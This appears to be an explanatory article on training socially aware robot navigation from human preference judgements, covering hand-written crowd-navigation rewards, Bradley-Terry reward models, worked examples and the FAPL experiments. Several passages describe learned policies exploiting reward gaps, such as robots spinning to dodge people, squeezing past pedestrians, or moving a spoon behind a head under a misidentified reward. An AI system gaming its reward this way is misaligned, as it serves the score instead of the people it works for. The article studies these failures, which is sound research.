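# Learning socially aware robot navigation from human preferences instead of demonstrations

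## Why ask people to judge a robot's path instead of showing it one?

Socially aware navigation is the branch of robotics concerned with getting a robot to its goal among people without collisions and in a way those people find comfortable and appropriate. For example, a delivery robot in a hospital corridor may meet a nurse walking towards it. The robot can move to one side early and slow down a little. It can also hold its line until the last metre and then swerve, stop abruptly in the middle so that she has to walk round it, or pass with its casing ten centimetres from her hip. All four options avoid a collision and get the robot to its goal, but most people would call only the first decent behaviour.

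In their survey *Socially Aware Navigation for Mobile Robots*, Kabir and Mysorewala (2025) trace the field back to the tour-guide robots that worked in museums in the late 1990s. Defining its central term took much longer. In *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms*, Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues (2023) define a socially navigating robot as one that reaches its own goals while adjusting its behaviour so that those around it are no worse off for its presence. They list eight principles: safety, comfort, legibility (people can tell from the motion what the robot is trying to do), politeness, following social norms, anticipating what others will do, taking the initiative when two parties block each other, and suiting all of this to the context.

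Fixed rules are awkward for social navigation because appropriate behavior depends on context. People keep a personal space of about 1.2 m, with an "intimate" zone inside 0.45 m, but they accept a closer pass in a narrow corridor. A robot rushing an emergency drug to a doctor can be less polite than one on a routine errand. Driving between two people may be fine, unless they are talking to each other. Francis and colleagues point out that people often don't put such norms into words.

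An engineer could try to write the norms down anyway, show the robot examples of good behaviour, or let the robot move and ask people what they think of it. The last option relies on an observation that Chen, Everett and colleagues (2017) made in *Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The details of social behaviour are hard to quantify, but people "can intuitively evaluate whether a behavior is acceptable". Instead of asking people, they wrote penalties by hand, as nearly everyone did at the time.

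### How a robot learns to move among people

The robot's *state* at any instant consists of its position, speed and goal, plus whatever its sensors detect about the people nearby. In each state it takes an *action*, usually a velocity for the next fraction of a second. A *trajectory* is the full record of states and actions from start to finish, and a *segment* is a short stretch of a trajectory. The robot's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it observes.

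Reinforcement learning finds a policy by trial and error. After each action, a formula returns a number, the *reward*, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over a trajectory. Later rewards usually count for less, so a quick arrival scores higher than a slow one. *Deep* reinforcement learning uses neural networks, which can handle the enormous number of situations a crowd produces. Training takes thousands of attempts, many of which end in a crash, so it happens in simulation among programmed pedestrians. The robot can learn manners during training only through the reward.

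### The standard reward and its gaps

One formula has had a remarkably long life in this field. It appears in Chen, Liu and colleagues (2016), *Decentralized Non-communicating Multiagent Collision Avoidance with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and Chen, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Crowd-Robot Interaction*, adopted it for SARL, a navigation method that later work often uses as a point of comparison. Let $d_t$ be the smallest gap in metres between the robot and any person during time step $t$. Then the reward is

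$$R_t = \begin{cases} -0.25 & \text{if } d_t < 0 \text{ (a collision)} \\ -0.1 + d_t/2 & \text{if } 0 \le d_t < 0.2 \\ 1 & \text{if the robot is at its goal} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The middle line penalizes the robot for getting too close to a person. The penalty rises from zero at 20 cm to 0.05 at 10 cm and 0.1 at contact. (The 2016 paper prints a minus sign before $d_t/2$, which would penalize wider gaps more heavily; the 2018 paper prints a plus.) A collision normally also ends the attempt, so the robot forfeits the +1. *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance* (Zhou, Piao and colleagues, 2025) still uses exactly these numbers in training, and *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026) keeps the 20 cm threshold and the +1.

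The formula scores all gaps above 20 cm the same, so a gap of 21 cm, deep inside anyone's personal space, counts the same as one of two metres. It also leaves out speed, the side on which the robot passes, and whether the robot has just cut through a conversation. The 2016 paper even treats 0.2 m as roughly the right distance between two agents and describes a gap above 0.4 m as too much slack.

Researchers also disagree about the distance at which discomfort starts. *Decentralized Structural-RNN for Robot Crowd Navigation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2020) sets the threshold at 0.25 m, while *SocNavGym* (2023), a simulator for training such robots, uses 0.6 m by default. Zhou and colleagues penalise the robot below 0.2 m during training but count anything under 0.5 m as discomfort when they evaluate it. *SocNavGym* makes the more basic objection that a distance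 rule misjudges discomfort at any threshold because it ignores the social situation.

A robot can exploit what the formula leaves out, earning a high score through behaviour the designer never wanted. This is called *reward exploitation*. *Feedback-efficient Active Preference Learning for Socially Aware Robot Navigation* (Wang, Wang and Min, 2022), which introduced the preference-learning method FAPL, gives the example of robots that keep turning 180 degrees to avoid hitting people or coming invasively close to them.

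The turning arises because SARL's simulated robot can choose any of 16 headings at every step, takes up its new velocity instantly, and incurs no penalty for turning. Spinning round to dodge someone therefore only delays it.

In the 2018 set-up, the robot can also get more reward by squeezing quickly past a person than by waiting. A reward loses a tenth of its value for every second the robot waits for it, assuming a preferred speed of 1 m/s. Suppose the robot is five seconds from its goal. Waiting one more second for a person to clear the way lowers the present value of the +1 for reaching the goal by about 0.06, from 0.59 to 0.53. The penalty for spending one time step 10 cm from that person is slightly smaller, at 0.05.

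It is harder to say how often trained robots behave this way. Wang and colleagues give the constant turning as an example but do not count how often it occurs. In a test with a physical robot, they set it to halt whenever its policy called for a turn of more than 90 degrees, to protect the hardware. One participant complained that under SARL the robot "always stopped immediately", which was unnerving and annoying. Sharp turns may well have triggered those halts, although the same person occasionally noticed halts in a robot trained on human preferences. In simulation, Zhou and colleagues saw milder behavior from the standard reward. The robot's path was generally smooth but changed direction abruptly near the end, when it had to dodge in an emergency.

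### Patching the formula

Designers usually respond to an exploit by adding another term to the reward function. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Mapless Crowd Navigation with Perceived Risk*, Anas, Ong and Malik (2023) rewarded their robot with +1 for each step that brought it nearer the goal and +1 for each step that turned it more towards the goal. A robot could collect these rewards forever by oscillating around the goal without reaching it, so they also subtracted 2 points per step, the most it could gain that way. *HEIGHT* (2024) adds a penalty for fast rotation. *Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots* (2026), which studies a walking robot in a maze without people, uses a similar penalty to stop the robot spinning at gaps. It also adds a small bonus for moving, because the robot could otherwise avoid hitting walls by standing still.

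Liu and colleagues fixed a different problem by changing the simulator. If simulated people step aside for the robot, it can learn to barge through and make everyone yield. So they had the simulated people react to one another and ignore the robot. This removes the incentive to barge, but it also means the robot trains among pedestrians who behave as if it were not there.

Designers also encode social norms as rewards and penalties. *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026) adds a reward for yielding to a pedestrian who crosses the robot's path. *Performance-Preserving Online Adaptation in Social Navigation via Diffusion Steering* (2026) applies a penalty of 0.25 for passing on the wrong side. To get robots to pass on the right, Chen, Everett and colleagues defined a penalty zone from 1 to 4 m ahead of the robot and up to 2 m to one side. The penalty applied only when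 the other party was approaching roughly head-on and the robot was more than 3 m from its goal. Overtaking and crossing needed separate zones.

The robots did pass correctly in every validation case, and the authors argue that such zones need not be precise. But shrinking the zones by 30% increased training from 700 attempts to 1,250, and enlarging them could make training unstable. Conventions also differ between countries, so someone has to redraw the zones for each place.

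Patches also interfere with one another. Zhou and colleagues added a penalty for sudden changes in the curvature of the path and tested it among 20 simulated pedestrians. For policies trained in equally dense crowds, collisions fell from 12.9% to 9.8% of runs, and jerky stretches of path fell by about 70%. But their measure of discomfort, which counts approaches within half a metre, rose from 7.6% to 9.0%. A formula cannot settle whether people would accept slightly closer passes in return for smoother paths, and no people took part in the test.

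*Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* (Soualhi, Saraydaryan and Matignon, 2026) is probably the most careful recent attempt to write such a reward by hand. It draws on proxemics, the study of the distances people keep from one another. Each simulated person is surrounded by a penalty that fades with distance, built from four overlapping zones, and the robot is rewarded for moving to where the penalty is lower. The paper reports consistent gains on social measures in simulation, so hand-written rewards are still improving. But the four zones take twelve hand-set numbers between them, and a program computed the improved measures from distance and smoothness, using much the same idea of comfort as the reward. *SPLC* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a formula may steer a robot neatly round one pedestrian but miss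 the lanes that a moving crowd forms.

### The trouble with showing

If nobody can write the rule, the obvious alternative is to show the robot examples of the desired behaviour. These examples, called *demonstrations*, come from a person steering the robot or from recordings of pedestrians. The robot can copy them directly, or an algorithm can infer a reward that would explain them, which is called inverse reinforcement learning.

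Demonstrations take effort to produce, and Chen, Liu and colleagues add that their quality limits how good the learned policy can be. They also contain mistakes, because someone steering a robot by keyboard will not always produce the path they intended. Even demonstrations without mistakes vary, because pedestrians differ from one another and the same pedestrian differs from one run to the next. The most serious problem for safety is that good demonstrations contain no collisions for the robot to learn from. Wang and colleagues warn that the resulting policy may account for comfort but not safety.

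Judging avoids several of these problems. A rater can mark down a simulated robot for running into someone, with no harm done, and need not be able to drive it any better. Not everyone agrees that demonstrations require more effort, though. *Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also criticizes hand-written rewards, but proposes to learn from just a few expert examples. The two approaches can also be combined. For FAPL, the researchers themselves steered the simulated robot through 500 demonstrations, then showed these to raters alongside the robot's own attempts, so that raters could choose a better path over a clumsy demonstration.

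### What people answer, and who they are

The simplest question to ask people is which of two options is better, called a *pairwise comparison*. In FAPL, each rater saw two segments of about 15 seconds and could choose either one or call it a tie. An algorithm can fit a reward to such choices using the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that links scores to the probability of each answer. *CHOP* (2026) uses comparisons between alternative routes, one of which is the recorded route. A *ranking* puts several options in order. *CHOP* describes an earlier system, HALO, that learns from actions people had ranked. A *rating* scores a single trajectory on a scale. Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues gathered 4,402 rated trajectories for *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking* (2025), drawn from a collection in which all but 182 were simulated.

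Wang and colleagues chose comparisons because they considered relative judgements much easier for people than scores. But a comparison doesn't show how well either robot behaved. If both behaved badly, it only identifies the less bad one. A rating does show how well a robot behaved, but it depends on raters using the scale in the same way.

Who answers also matters. A person walking near the robot feels how close it comes and hears it brake. Someone watching a recording can see the whole scene and judge many more trajectories, including dangerous ones, but has nothing at stake. In the FAPL tests, ten people walked about in a hall with the robot and scored its comfort and naturalness from 1 to 5. Those who had been within 0.6 m of it for more than two seconds gave the policies different comfort scores. The rest tended to give all of them middling scores, which the FAPL paper attributes to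 a lack of direct experience. The two groups agreed more closely on naturalness, apparently because the robot's sudden stops were loud enough to notice from a distance. The sample is small, but the result suggests that distant observers may miss discomfort that people beside the robot feel.

The robot's owner may have different priorities too. A hospital that pays for deliveries has reason to care about lateness, while a nurse in the corridor has reason to care about being bumped. A developer knows what the robot can do and may forgive behavior that would startle a stranger. In practice, the people who stand in for the public are often close to being developers themselves. For example, the ten raters whose comparisons trained FAPL were all students or professionals in robotics.

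In *SPLC*, the preferences reflect only the developers' view. A program called a *simulated rater* labels each pair of segments in the same form as a human would, but using rules the developers wrote. The rules favor the segment without a collision and otherwise the one that made more progress towards the goal, with a small adjustment for time spent dangerously close to a pedestrian.

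## How do comparisons and ratings become a reward?

A rater watches two clips of a robot and gives one answer about perhaps 15 seconds of driving, but reinforcement learning needs a number after every action. To produce these numbers, an algorithm starts with a guess at the reward, predicts the answers a person judging by that reward would probably give, and adjusts the guess until the predictions match the real answers. Researchers call the fitted function a *reward model*.

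Christiano, Leike and colleagues developed the neural-network version of this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), and Wang and colleagues used its formulas for FAPL. The core formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) still describes as the common choice.

### From scores to choices

Let $\hat r(s,a)$ be the score that the reward model gives to action $a$ in state $s$. The score of a segment $\sigma$ is the sum over its steps:

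$$\hat R(\sigma) = \sum_{(s,a)\in\sigma} \hat r(s,a).$$

The Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, turns two such totals into a probability. Give each segment a strength of $e^{\hat R}$, which is always positive, and assume that the rater picks each segment in proportion to its strength. The probability of preferring A to B, written $A \succ B$, is then

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{\hat R(A)}}{e^{\hat R(A)}+e^{\hat R(B)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat R(A)-\hat R(B))}}.$$

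Dividing top and bottom by $e^{\hat R(A)}$ gives the second form, which is the logistic function of the difference. Equal totals give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Elo ratings in chess similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to predict how often the stronger one wins. In this model, people usually choose the segment with the higher total, but they choose the lower one more often when the totals are close.

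The rater's answer becomes a label with two parts, $(1, 0)$ for A and $(0, 1)$ for B. The algorithm then minimises the cross-entropy between labels and predictions, summed over all the comparisons:

$$L = -\sum \big[\mu_A \ln P(A \succ B) + \mu_B \ln P(B \succ A)\big],$$

where $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the two parts of the label. After a clear choice only one term survives, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual answer. Confident mistakes therefore cost the most.

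A tie gets the label $(0.5, 0.5)$. The loss is then lowest when the model predicts 0.5, so training on a tie pulls the two totals together. If a rater could not compare the clips, Christiano and colleagues dropped the pair. The same loss also accepts graded labels, such as the $(0.9, 0.1)$ that Chen and colleagues use in *SPLC* when only one segment contains a collision. With that label, the loss is lowest when the preferred segment's total is about 2.2 higher than the other's, whereas with $(1, 0)$ a bigger lead always lowers the loss.

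People sometimes press the wrong button even when the right answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which replaces $P$ with $0.9P + 0.05$. If a rater chooses an answer to which the model gave a probability of 0.001, the loss is 6.9 without this adjustment and 3.0 with it, so a single mistake distorts the fit less.

### One comparison worked through

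Suppose the reward model has two weights and scores a whole path as 2 × clearance − 0.3 × time, where clearance is the smallest gap to a person in metres and time is in seconds. Path A has a clearance of 1.2 m and takes 12 s, while path B has a clearance of 0.5 m and takes 9 s.

$$\hat R(A) = 2.4 - 3.6 = -1.2, \qquad \hat R(B) = 1.0 - 2.7 = -1.7.$$

The difference is 0.5, so the model predicts that the rater will choose A with probability 0.62. Say the rater does choose A. The algorithm now shifts each weight in the direction that makes this answer more likely, by an amount equal to the step size times $(1-P)$ times the gap between the paths on that feature. Path A has 0.7 m more clearance and takes 3 s longer. With a step size of 0.1,

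$$2 + 0.1 \times 0.38 \times 0.7 \approx 2.03, \qquad 0.3 - 0.1 \times 0.38 \times 3 \approx 0.19.$$

The difference between the paths grows to 0.86, and the probability of A rises to 0.70. If the rater had called it a tie, the weights would have moved the other way, to about 1.99 and 0.34, and the probability would have dropped to 0.59.

The update changed almost only the time weight, although the rater may have picked A purely for the extra room. A single answer is equally consistent with "clearance matters more" and "time matters less". The time weight changed more only because the paths differ by 3 in seconds and by 0.7 in metres. If clearance were measured in centimetres, most of the change would have been to the clearance weight. Later comparisons can correct this if some of them include quick paths with plenty of room or slow paths that pass too close.

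### Ratings, rankings and richer models

The simplest way to use ratings is regression. If $y_i$ is the rating of trajectory $i$, the algorithm minimises $\sum_i (\hat R(\tau_i) - y_i)^2$, so that the model's total reward for each trajectory comes close to the person's rating. Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues gathered rated trajectories of this kind.

*Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2023) treats ratings as classes such as "bad", "ok" and "good". The method rescales each segment's total predicted reward to between 0 and 1 and divides that range into one band per class. A segment most probably belongs to the class whose band contains its total. The method sets the boundaries so that each band holds as many segments as the rater put in that class, which allows for a rater who seldom says "good".

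White and colleagues argue that a comparison carries at most one bit of information. In their simulations, programs answered 1,000 queries for a two-legged walker and 2,000 for a four-legged robot. Ratings with five or six classes beat comparisons for the walker. For the four-legged robot, two or three classes beat comparisons but more classes worsened performance, so one scale may not suit every task. They report that people found rating less demanding and frustrating than comparing, which conflicts with the reason Wang and colleagues gave for choosing comparisons.

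*Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) argues that classification ignores the order of the classes, and also tries regression. This criticism seems overstated for this model, because its bands lie in order along the range and the loss grows as a segment's total moves further from the right band. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) also learns a reward from rating classes alone.

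For rankings, the Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to any number of options. It imagines the rater choosing the best option first, then the best of those left, and so on. If option $j$ in the ranking has score $\theta_j$, then

$$P(\text{ranking}) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} \frac{e^{\theta_j}}{\sum_{k=j}^{n} e^{\theta_k}}.$$

Suppose the example also has a path C, with 0.4 m of clearance and a time of 10 s, which scores −2.2. Under the original weights, A is chosen first from the three paths with probability 0.51, and B is then chosen over C with probability 0.62. The ranking A, B, C therefore has probability 0.32, about twice the one in six expected by chance. *HALO* (Seneviratne, An and colleagues, 2025) fits a reward to ranked robot actions with this formula, though a program built each ranking from people's yes-or-no answers.

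The two-weight model also gives every extra metre of clearance the same bonus, but most people would care a great deal about the step from 0.3 to 1.3 m and hardly at all about the step from 5 to 6 m. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) allow a nonlinear reward by using a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over whole functions that assumes trajectories with similar features earn similar rewards. The distribution narrows after each answer, and it gives a best estimate and a margin of uncertainty for any new trajectory. They replace the logistic curve with the very similar cumulative normal curve. To keep the computation manageable, they describe each trajectory by a handful of features, such as speed and distance to another car.

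A neural network can work from the raw states and actions, but summing its outputs still gives every moment equal weight. People may instead judge a clip by its most striking moment, such as a near miss in the middle of smooth driving. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, therefore replaced the plain sum with

$$\hat R(\sigma) = \sum_t w_t\, \hat r_t,$$

where the reward $\hat r_t$ depends on everything that has happened in the segment so far and the weight $w_t$ depends on the whole segment. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, produces both.

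Kim and colleagues answered the queries themselves, between 100 and 1,000 per dataset. On mazes that a simulated four-legged robot had to cross, policies trained on their reward averaged 49 on a scale where an expert scores 100. Policies trained with the standard model, which uses equal weights, averaged 20, and those trained on the benchmark's own reward averaged 59. The gain over the standard model was much smaller on robot-arm tasks, 75 against 73. In the maze clips they plotted, the weights rose sharply when the robot turned towards the goal or flipped over.

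The maze experiments included no pedestrians, so their results are only suggestive for social navigation. The method also trains the policy on $\hat r_t$ without the weight $w_t$. If the model accounts for a rater's dislike of a near miss mainly through a large weight, the robot may receive only a mild penalty for the near miss.

### What the answers leave open

Even unlimited comparisons do not fully determine the reward, including its *scale*. Doubling all rewards leaves the best path unchanged, but the model then predicts more consistent answers. In the worked example, the probability of A would rise from 0.62 to 0.73. The size of the fitted reward therefore reflects both how much people care and how carefully they answer, and the comparisons can't separate the two. If the raters never contradict themselves, the fit can keep improving as the rewards grow.

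The *offset* causes more trouble. Adding a constant $c$ to the reward for every second raises the totals of two 15-second clips by $15c$ each, so the difference between them and all the predicted answers stay the same. A penalty of 0.3 per second and a bonus of 0.3 per second therefore fit such data equally well. But a robot that earns a bonus for every second until it reaches its goal gets the most reward by never arriving. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, found that in grid-world tasks that end at a goal, the standard model did catastrophically badly unless they corrected for this.

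The worked example avoids the problem because it compares whole paths of different lengths. Other methods set the offset by convention. Christiano and colleagues shift the fitted rewards to an average of zero. Many experiments also make every attempt last equally long, so the offset no longer matters. Bıyık and colleagues set the reward to zero at one arbitrary trajectory, which is harmless because they score whole trajectories instead of steps.

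Regression on ratings does determine the offset, but not necessarily at a sensible value. A 15-second clip rated 3 out of 5 implies an average reward of +0.2 per second, so the robot again earns more by taking longer.

### Do people add up the reward?

All of this assumes that raters judge a clip by the reward collected within it, which Knox and colleagues call its *partial return*. In their example, two clips show a speeding car. In the first, the car is heading for a brick wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the second, the car avoids a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would prefer the second.

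Their alternative is *regret*, or how far the behaviour in the clip falls short of the best possible. Let $V^*(s)$ be the most reward the robot could still collect from state $s$. When actions have predictable results, a segment that starts in $s_0$ and ends in $s_k$ has

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \big[R(\sigma) + V^*(s_k)\big],$$

and the probability of preferring A is the logistic function of regret(B) − regret(A). Take a robot 10 seconds from its goal that loses 1 point per second. In clip A it drives towards the goal for two seconds, and in clip B it drives away for two seconds. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the standard model predicts a coin toss. Clip A has no regret. Clip B has a regret of 4, because the robot ends 12 seconds from the goal instead of 8, and the regret model gives A a probability of 0.98.

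Knox and colleagues tested both models on 1,812 comparisons from 50 people recruited online, who judged a delivery van moving on a 10 × 10 grid after learning the true reward as dollar gains and losses. The regret model predicted their choices with an average loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. It typically gave the actual answer a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for partial return. Regret describes these choices better, but neither model predicts individual answers well. The regret model also produced near-optimal policies more often with small sets of comparisons, though both models always did with large sets.

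*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, by Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, then tested whether people can learn to judge in the way an algorithm assumes. Teaching participants to calculate partial return or regret shifted their answers towards the model they had learned. When participants moved to a different game, only the partial-return lesson still had an effect. Even so, untrained participants in that game followed regret more closely than those taught partial return followed partial return.

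These results favour regret, but it is harder to use. The algorithm needs the best possible behaviour under each reward it considers, so it has to solve the task again whenever its reward estimate changes. Knox and colleagues approximate that behaviour from a set of ready-made policies. The rater also has to recognise good decisions, which is harder in a crowd than on a small grid. Because pedestrians are unpredictable, a robot may dart into a gap that happens to stay open, and raters could reasonably judge either the risky decision or the lucky result. For this reason, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues treat judging by results as a separate model.

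*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) points out that if people judge by regret but the algorithm assumes they judge by summed reward, it learns the *optimal advantage* instead of the reward. The optimal advantage is zero for the best action in a state and negative for any other, so a robot that maximised it exactly would still behave well. But the summing model doesn't determine the offset, so an unnoticed constant added to the learned values could again teach the robot to avoid its goal.

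### When a good fit trains a bad robot

A reward model can predict people's answers accurately even if it rewards the wrong behavior. If the robots that keep their distance in the judged clips are also the slow ones, a reward for slowness predicts the answers as well as a reward for distance. Fixing this requires clips that break the pattern, such as a slow robot passing close to people, rather than more raters.

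Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, measured how much damage this can do. They used three simulated robot-arm tasks with a known true reward, and a program compared trajectories by that reward, so the comparisons contained no human error. For each task, they fitted a reward model to 52,326 comparisons, then trained one policy on that model and another on the true reward.

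| Task | Unseen comparisons predicted correctly | Success with fitted reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the fitted reward scored the failing policy higher than the successful one, so the fault was in the reward rather than the training algorithm. In the feeding task, nearly all the example trajectories approached the mouth from the front, and the model learned to reward a smaller *signed* distance between spoon and mouth. That distance keeps decreasing after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the head. In the reaching task, faster movements had slightly higher reward in the examples, and the arm learned to spin at speeds that rarely appeared in them.

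*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) compares such failures to a known case from a video game, where the coin was always on the right during training and the program learned to run right instead of fetching it.

Tien and colleagues also looked at what makes the problem worse. Removing irrelevant inputs helped greatly in the reaching task, but not in the feeding task, where the misleading input was itself relevant. Errors in the answers lowered the policy's performance even though the reward model's accuracy on unseen comparisons stayed high. When the reward model could not observe the food, success at feeding fell from 97% to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled what was on it. A policy trained on the true reward, also without observing the food, succeeded 99% of the time.

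Hidden information is a realistic worry for navigation. FAPL's reward model receives each person's position and heading, but not whether two people are talking. If a rater marks a robot down for driving through a conversation, the model can detect that conversation only indirectly. The Tien experiments did not involve people walking past a robot, so their failure rates do not carry over to navigation. Still, accuracy on unseen comparisons is not enough to show that a reward is safe to train on, so someone also has to watch what the trained robot does.

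### Training the robot on the fitted reward

The reward model replaces the hand-written formula, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm uses it to train the policy. Christiano and colleagues train the policy and the reward model at the same time. The robot practises while people compare clips of its latest behaviour, and their answers update the reward model. They found that collecting answers during training kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the reward. If an arm starts to spin, for example, raters soon see it and can rate it lower.

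The reward therefore changes while the robot is still learning from it. Christiano and colleagues handled this by using algorithms that learn from fresh experience. Algorithms that store and reuse past steps, each consisting of a state, an action, the next state and a reward, need less practice, but their stored rewards go out of date. To fix this, *PEBBLE* (2021) introduced a method that recalculates all the stored rewards after every update of the reward model. FAPL does the same.

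In the *offline* version, the reward model labels a fixed set of recorded steps, as in *SPLC*, and the algorithm learns a policy from them without the robot practising. This avoids trial and error among real people, but raters get no chance to correct new behaviour before the robot is in use. A reward model can also be used without a learned policy. Seneviratne and colleagues, for example, add theirs as an extra cost in a conventional path planner.

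Designers may want to keep part of the hand-written reward, since nobody needs a survey to establish that collisions are bad. The obvious method is to add the two rewards together, but the scale of the fitted one is partly arbitrary, so someone has to choose by hand how much it counts. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) instead fits the comparisons to the sum

$$\hat r(s,a) = r^0(s,a) + r'(s,a),$$

where $r^0$ is the reward that the designer starts with and $r'$ is a learned correction, which also receives the value of $r^0$ as an input. People's answers then determine how large the correction should be.

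The starting reward still needs a sensible scale. The standard navigation formula subtracts 0.25 for a collision. If this penalty is used in the Bradley–Terry model without rescaling, it alone implies that people would prefer the clip without the collision only 56% of the time, and the learned correction would have to account for any stronger preference.

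## What happens when a navigation policy is trained on human judgements?

Wang and colleagues describe FAPL (2022) as the first use of active preference learning for socially aware navigation. In active preference learning, the algorithm chooses which questions to ask raters. An untrained robot drives more or less at random, and a rater can't teach it much by comparing two clips of random driving. Much of the human effort then goes into getting the robot to do anything sensible. FAPL therefore fills the robot's memory with better material before asking anyone for a judgement.

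### From keyboard to policy

The researchers themselves first drove the simulated robot to its goal 500 times, using a keyboard to set its speed in two directions. The system stores each step of these runs as a state, an action and the next state. The raters' judgements supply the rewards later.

Next, the robot explored on its own for 3,000 episodes (an episode is one attempt from start to finish). Its only reward was for reaching states unlike the ones it had already visited:

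$$R_{\text{explore}}(s_t)=\log\Big(1+\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big\|s_t-s_t^{(i)}\big\|\Big),$$

where $s_t^{(1)},\dots,s_t^{(k)}$ are the $k$ stored states closest to the current one. If they lie 0.1 away on average, the robot earns about 0.1, and if they lie 2 away it earns 1.1. This pushes the robot towards unfamiliar situations, which can include collisions and near misses. Wang and colleagues set aside the first 1,000 episodes, in which the robot still moved incoherently. Raters started with clips from the remaining 2,000 episodes and from the demonstrations.

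Ten raters then made 1,500 comparisons between 15-second clips, about 150 each. FAPL selected the pairs for which its reward model's predictions were least certain. The reward model, a small three-layer neural network, supplies the entire reward. There is no hand-written collision penalty, so if the robot learns to avoid people, it does so because raters preferred clips in which it did.

Finally, the system trained the policy for 10,000 episodes with *soft actor-critic*, a reinforcement learning algorithm that can reuse stored steps. Each time the reward model changed, the system rescored all the stored steps, including those from the 1,000 episodes it had set aside, so a single answer from a rater can change the reward for steps that no rater saw.

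### The simulated test

The test used a 22 by 20 m space with 5, 10 or 15 simulated pedestrians, who reacted to one another but ignored the robot. The robot could see only a 90-degree wedge ahead of it.

Wang and colleagues compared FAPL with four established methods. ORCA is a classical rule that computes a collision-free velocity, assuming everyone else does the same. CADRL, SARL and RGL are neural networks trained on the standard hand-written reward. CADRL considers the robot and one person at a time, SARL learns which people in a crowd matter most, and RGL treats the crowd as a graph and plans ahead by predicting how people will move. The researchers also trained APL, which is FAPL without the demonstrations and the exploration, on a separate set of 1,500 human comparisons.

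Each method ran through 500 new scenarios per crowd size. *Discomfort frequency* is the share of time the robot spent within 0.3 m of a person.

| Method | Discomfort, 5 people | Discomfort, 10 people | Discomfort, 15 people | Time to goal, 10 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CADRL | 0.203 | 0.258 | 0.435 | 34.7 s |
| SARL | 0.137 | 0.172 | 0.251 | 32.5 s |
| RGL | 0.288 | 0.354 | 0.474 | 27.4 s |
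| APL | 0.029 | 0.043 | 0.061 | 28.7 s |
| FAPL | 0.018 | 0.025 | 0.048 | 30.1 s |

With ten pedestrians, FAPL's robot spent 2.5% of its time too close to someone, compared with 17.2% for SARL, and arrived 2.4 seconds sooner. RGL was the fastest of the five and the most intrusive. These figures exclude ORCA because it collided so often. The other methods reached the goal about as often as FAPL with five pedestrians, but less often than FAPL as the crowd grew.

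APL, which uses neither demonstrations nor exploration, achieved most of the drop in discomfort, reaching 0.043. FAPL, which adds both, lowered it further to 0.025 but made the robot 1.4 seconds slower. FAPL started out worse than APL, but overtook it after about 3,000 training episodes and reached its best performance much sooner. Because APL lacks both additions, the experiment doesn't separate their effects. FAPL also had more human help, because the 500 keyboard runs came on top of an equal number of comparisons. At 30 seconds each, the runs added about four hours of driving.

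It is hard to know how much of FAPL's large advantage over the older methods is due to human judgement. The standard reward penalises a robot for coming within 0.2 m of a person, while the test counted anything below 0.3 m as discomfort. The older methods therefore received no penalty for distances between 0.2 and 0.3 m, whereas FAPL's raters could mark down any distance they disliked. That freedom is a large part of the appeal of using human judgements, but a hand-written penalty starting at 0.3 m would have been a stronger baseline.

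The robot's narrow field of view put the competing methods at a further disadvantage, because earlier work had let the robot see in all directions. Wang and colleagues partly attribute RGL's poor results to this restriction. FAPL differs from SARL in its learning algorithm as well, and none of the competing methods learned from demonstrations alone. The reported times also need careful interpretation, because CADRL averaged 41.3 seconds with 15 pedestrians even though runs counted as timed out after 40 seconds. Wang and colleagues do not report how often their raters agreed, so it is unclear whether the reward model learned a shared standard or an average of ten different ones.

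### Ten people in a hall

Wang and colleagues then tested FAPL, APL and SARL on a physical robot in an open area of about 23 by 16 m. Ten people (two women and eight men, average age 22) walked between assigned points in two groups. Each group did one test with each policy in each of three scenarios, for a total of 18 tests. The order was random, and the participants did not know which policy was controlling the robot.

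Participants who came close to the robot favoured FAPL for both comfort and naturalness, while those who kept further away saw little difference in comfort. In interviews, one participant said they liked that FAPL's robot turned right to make room before it got close. Another noticed that it took a detour from the start, whereas SARL's robot drove straight into the middle of the crowd.

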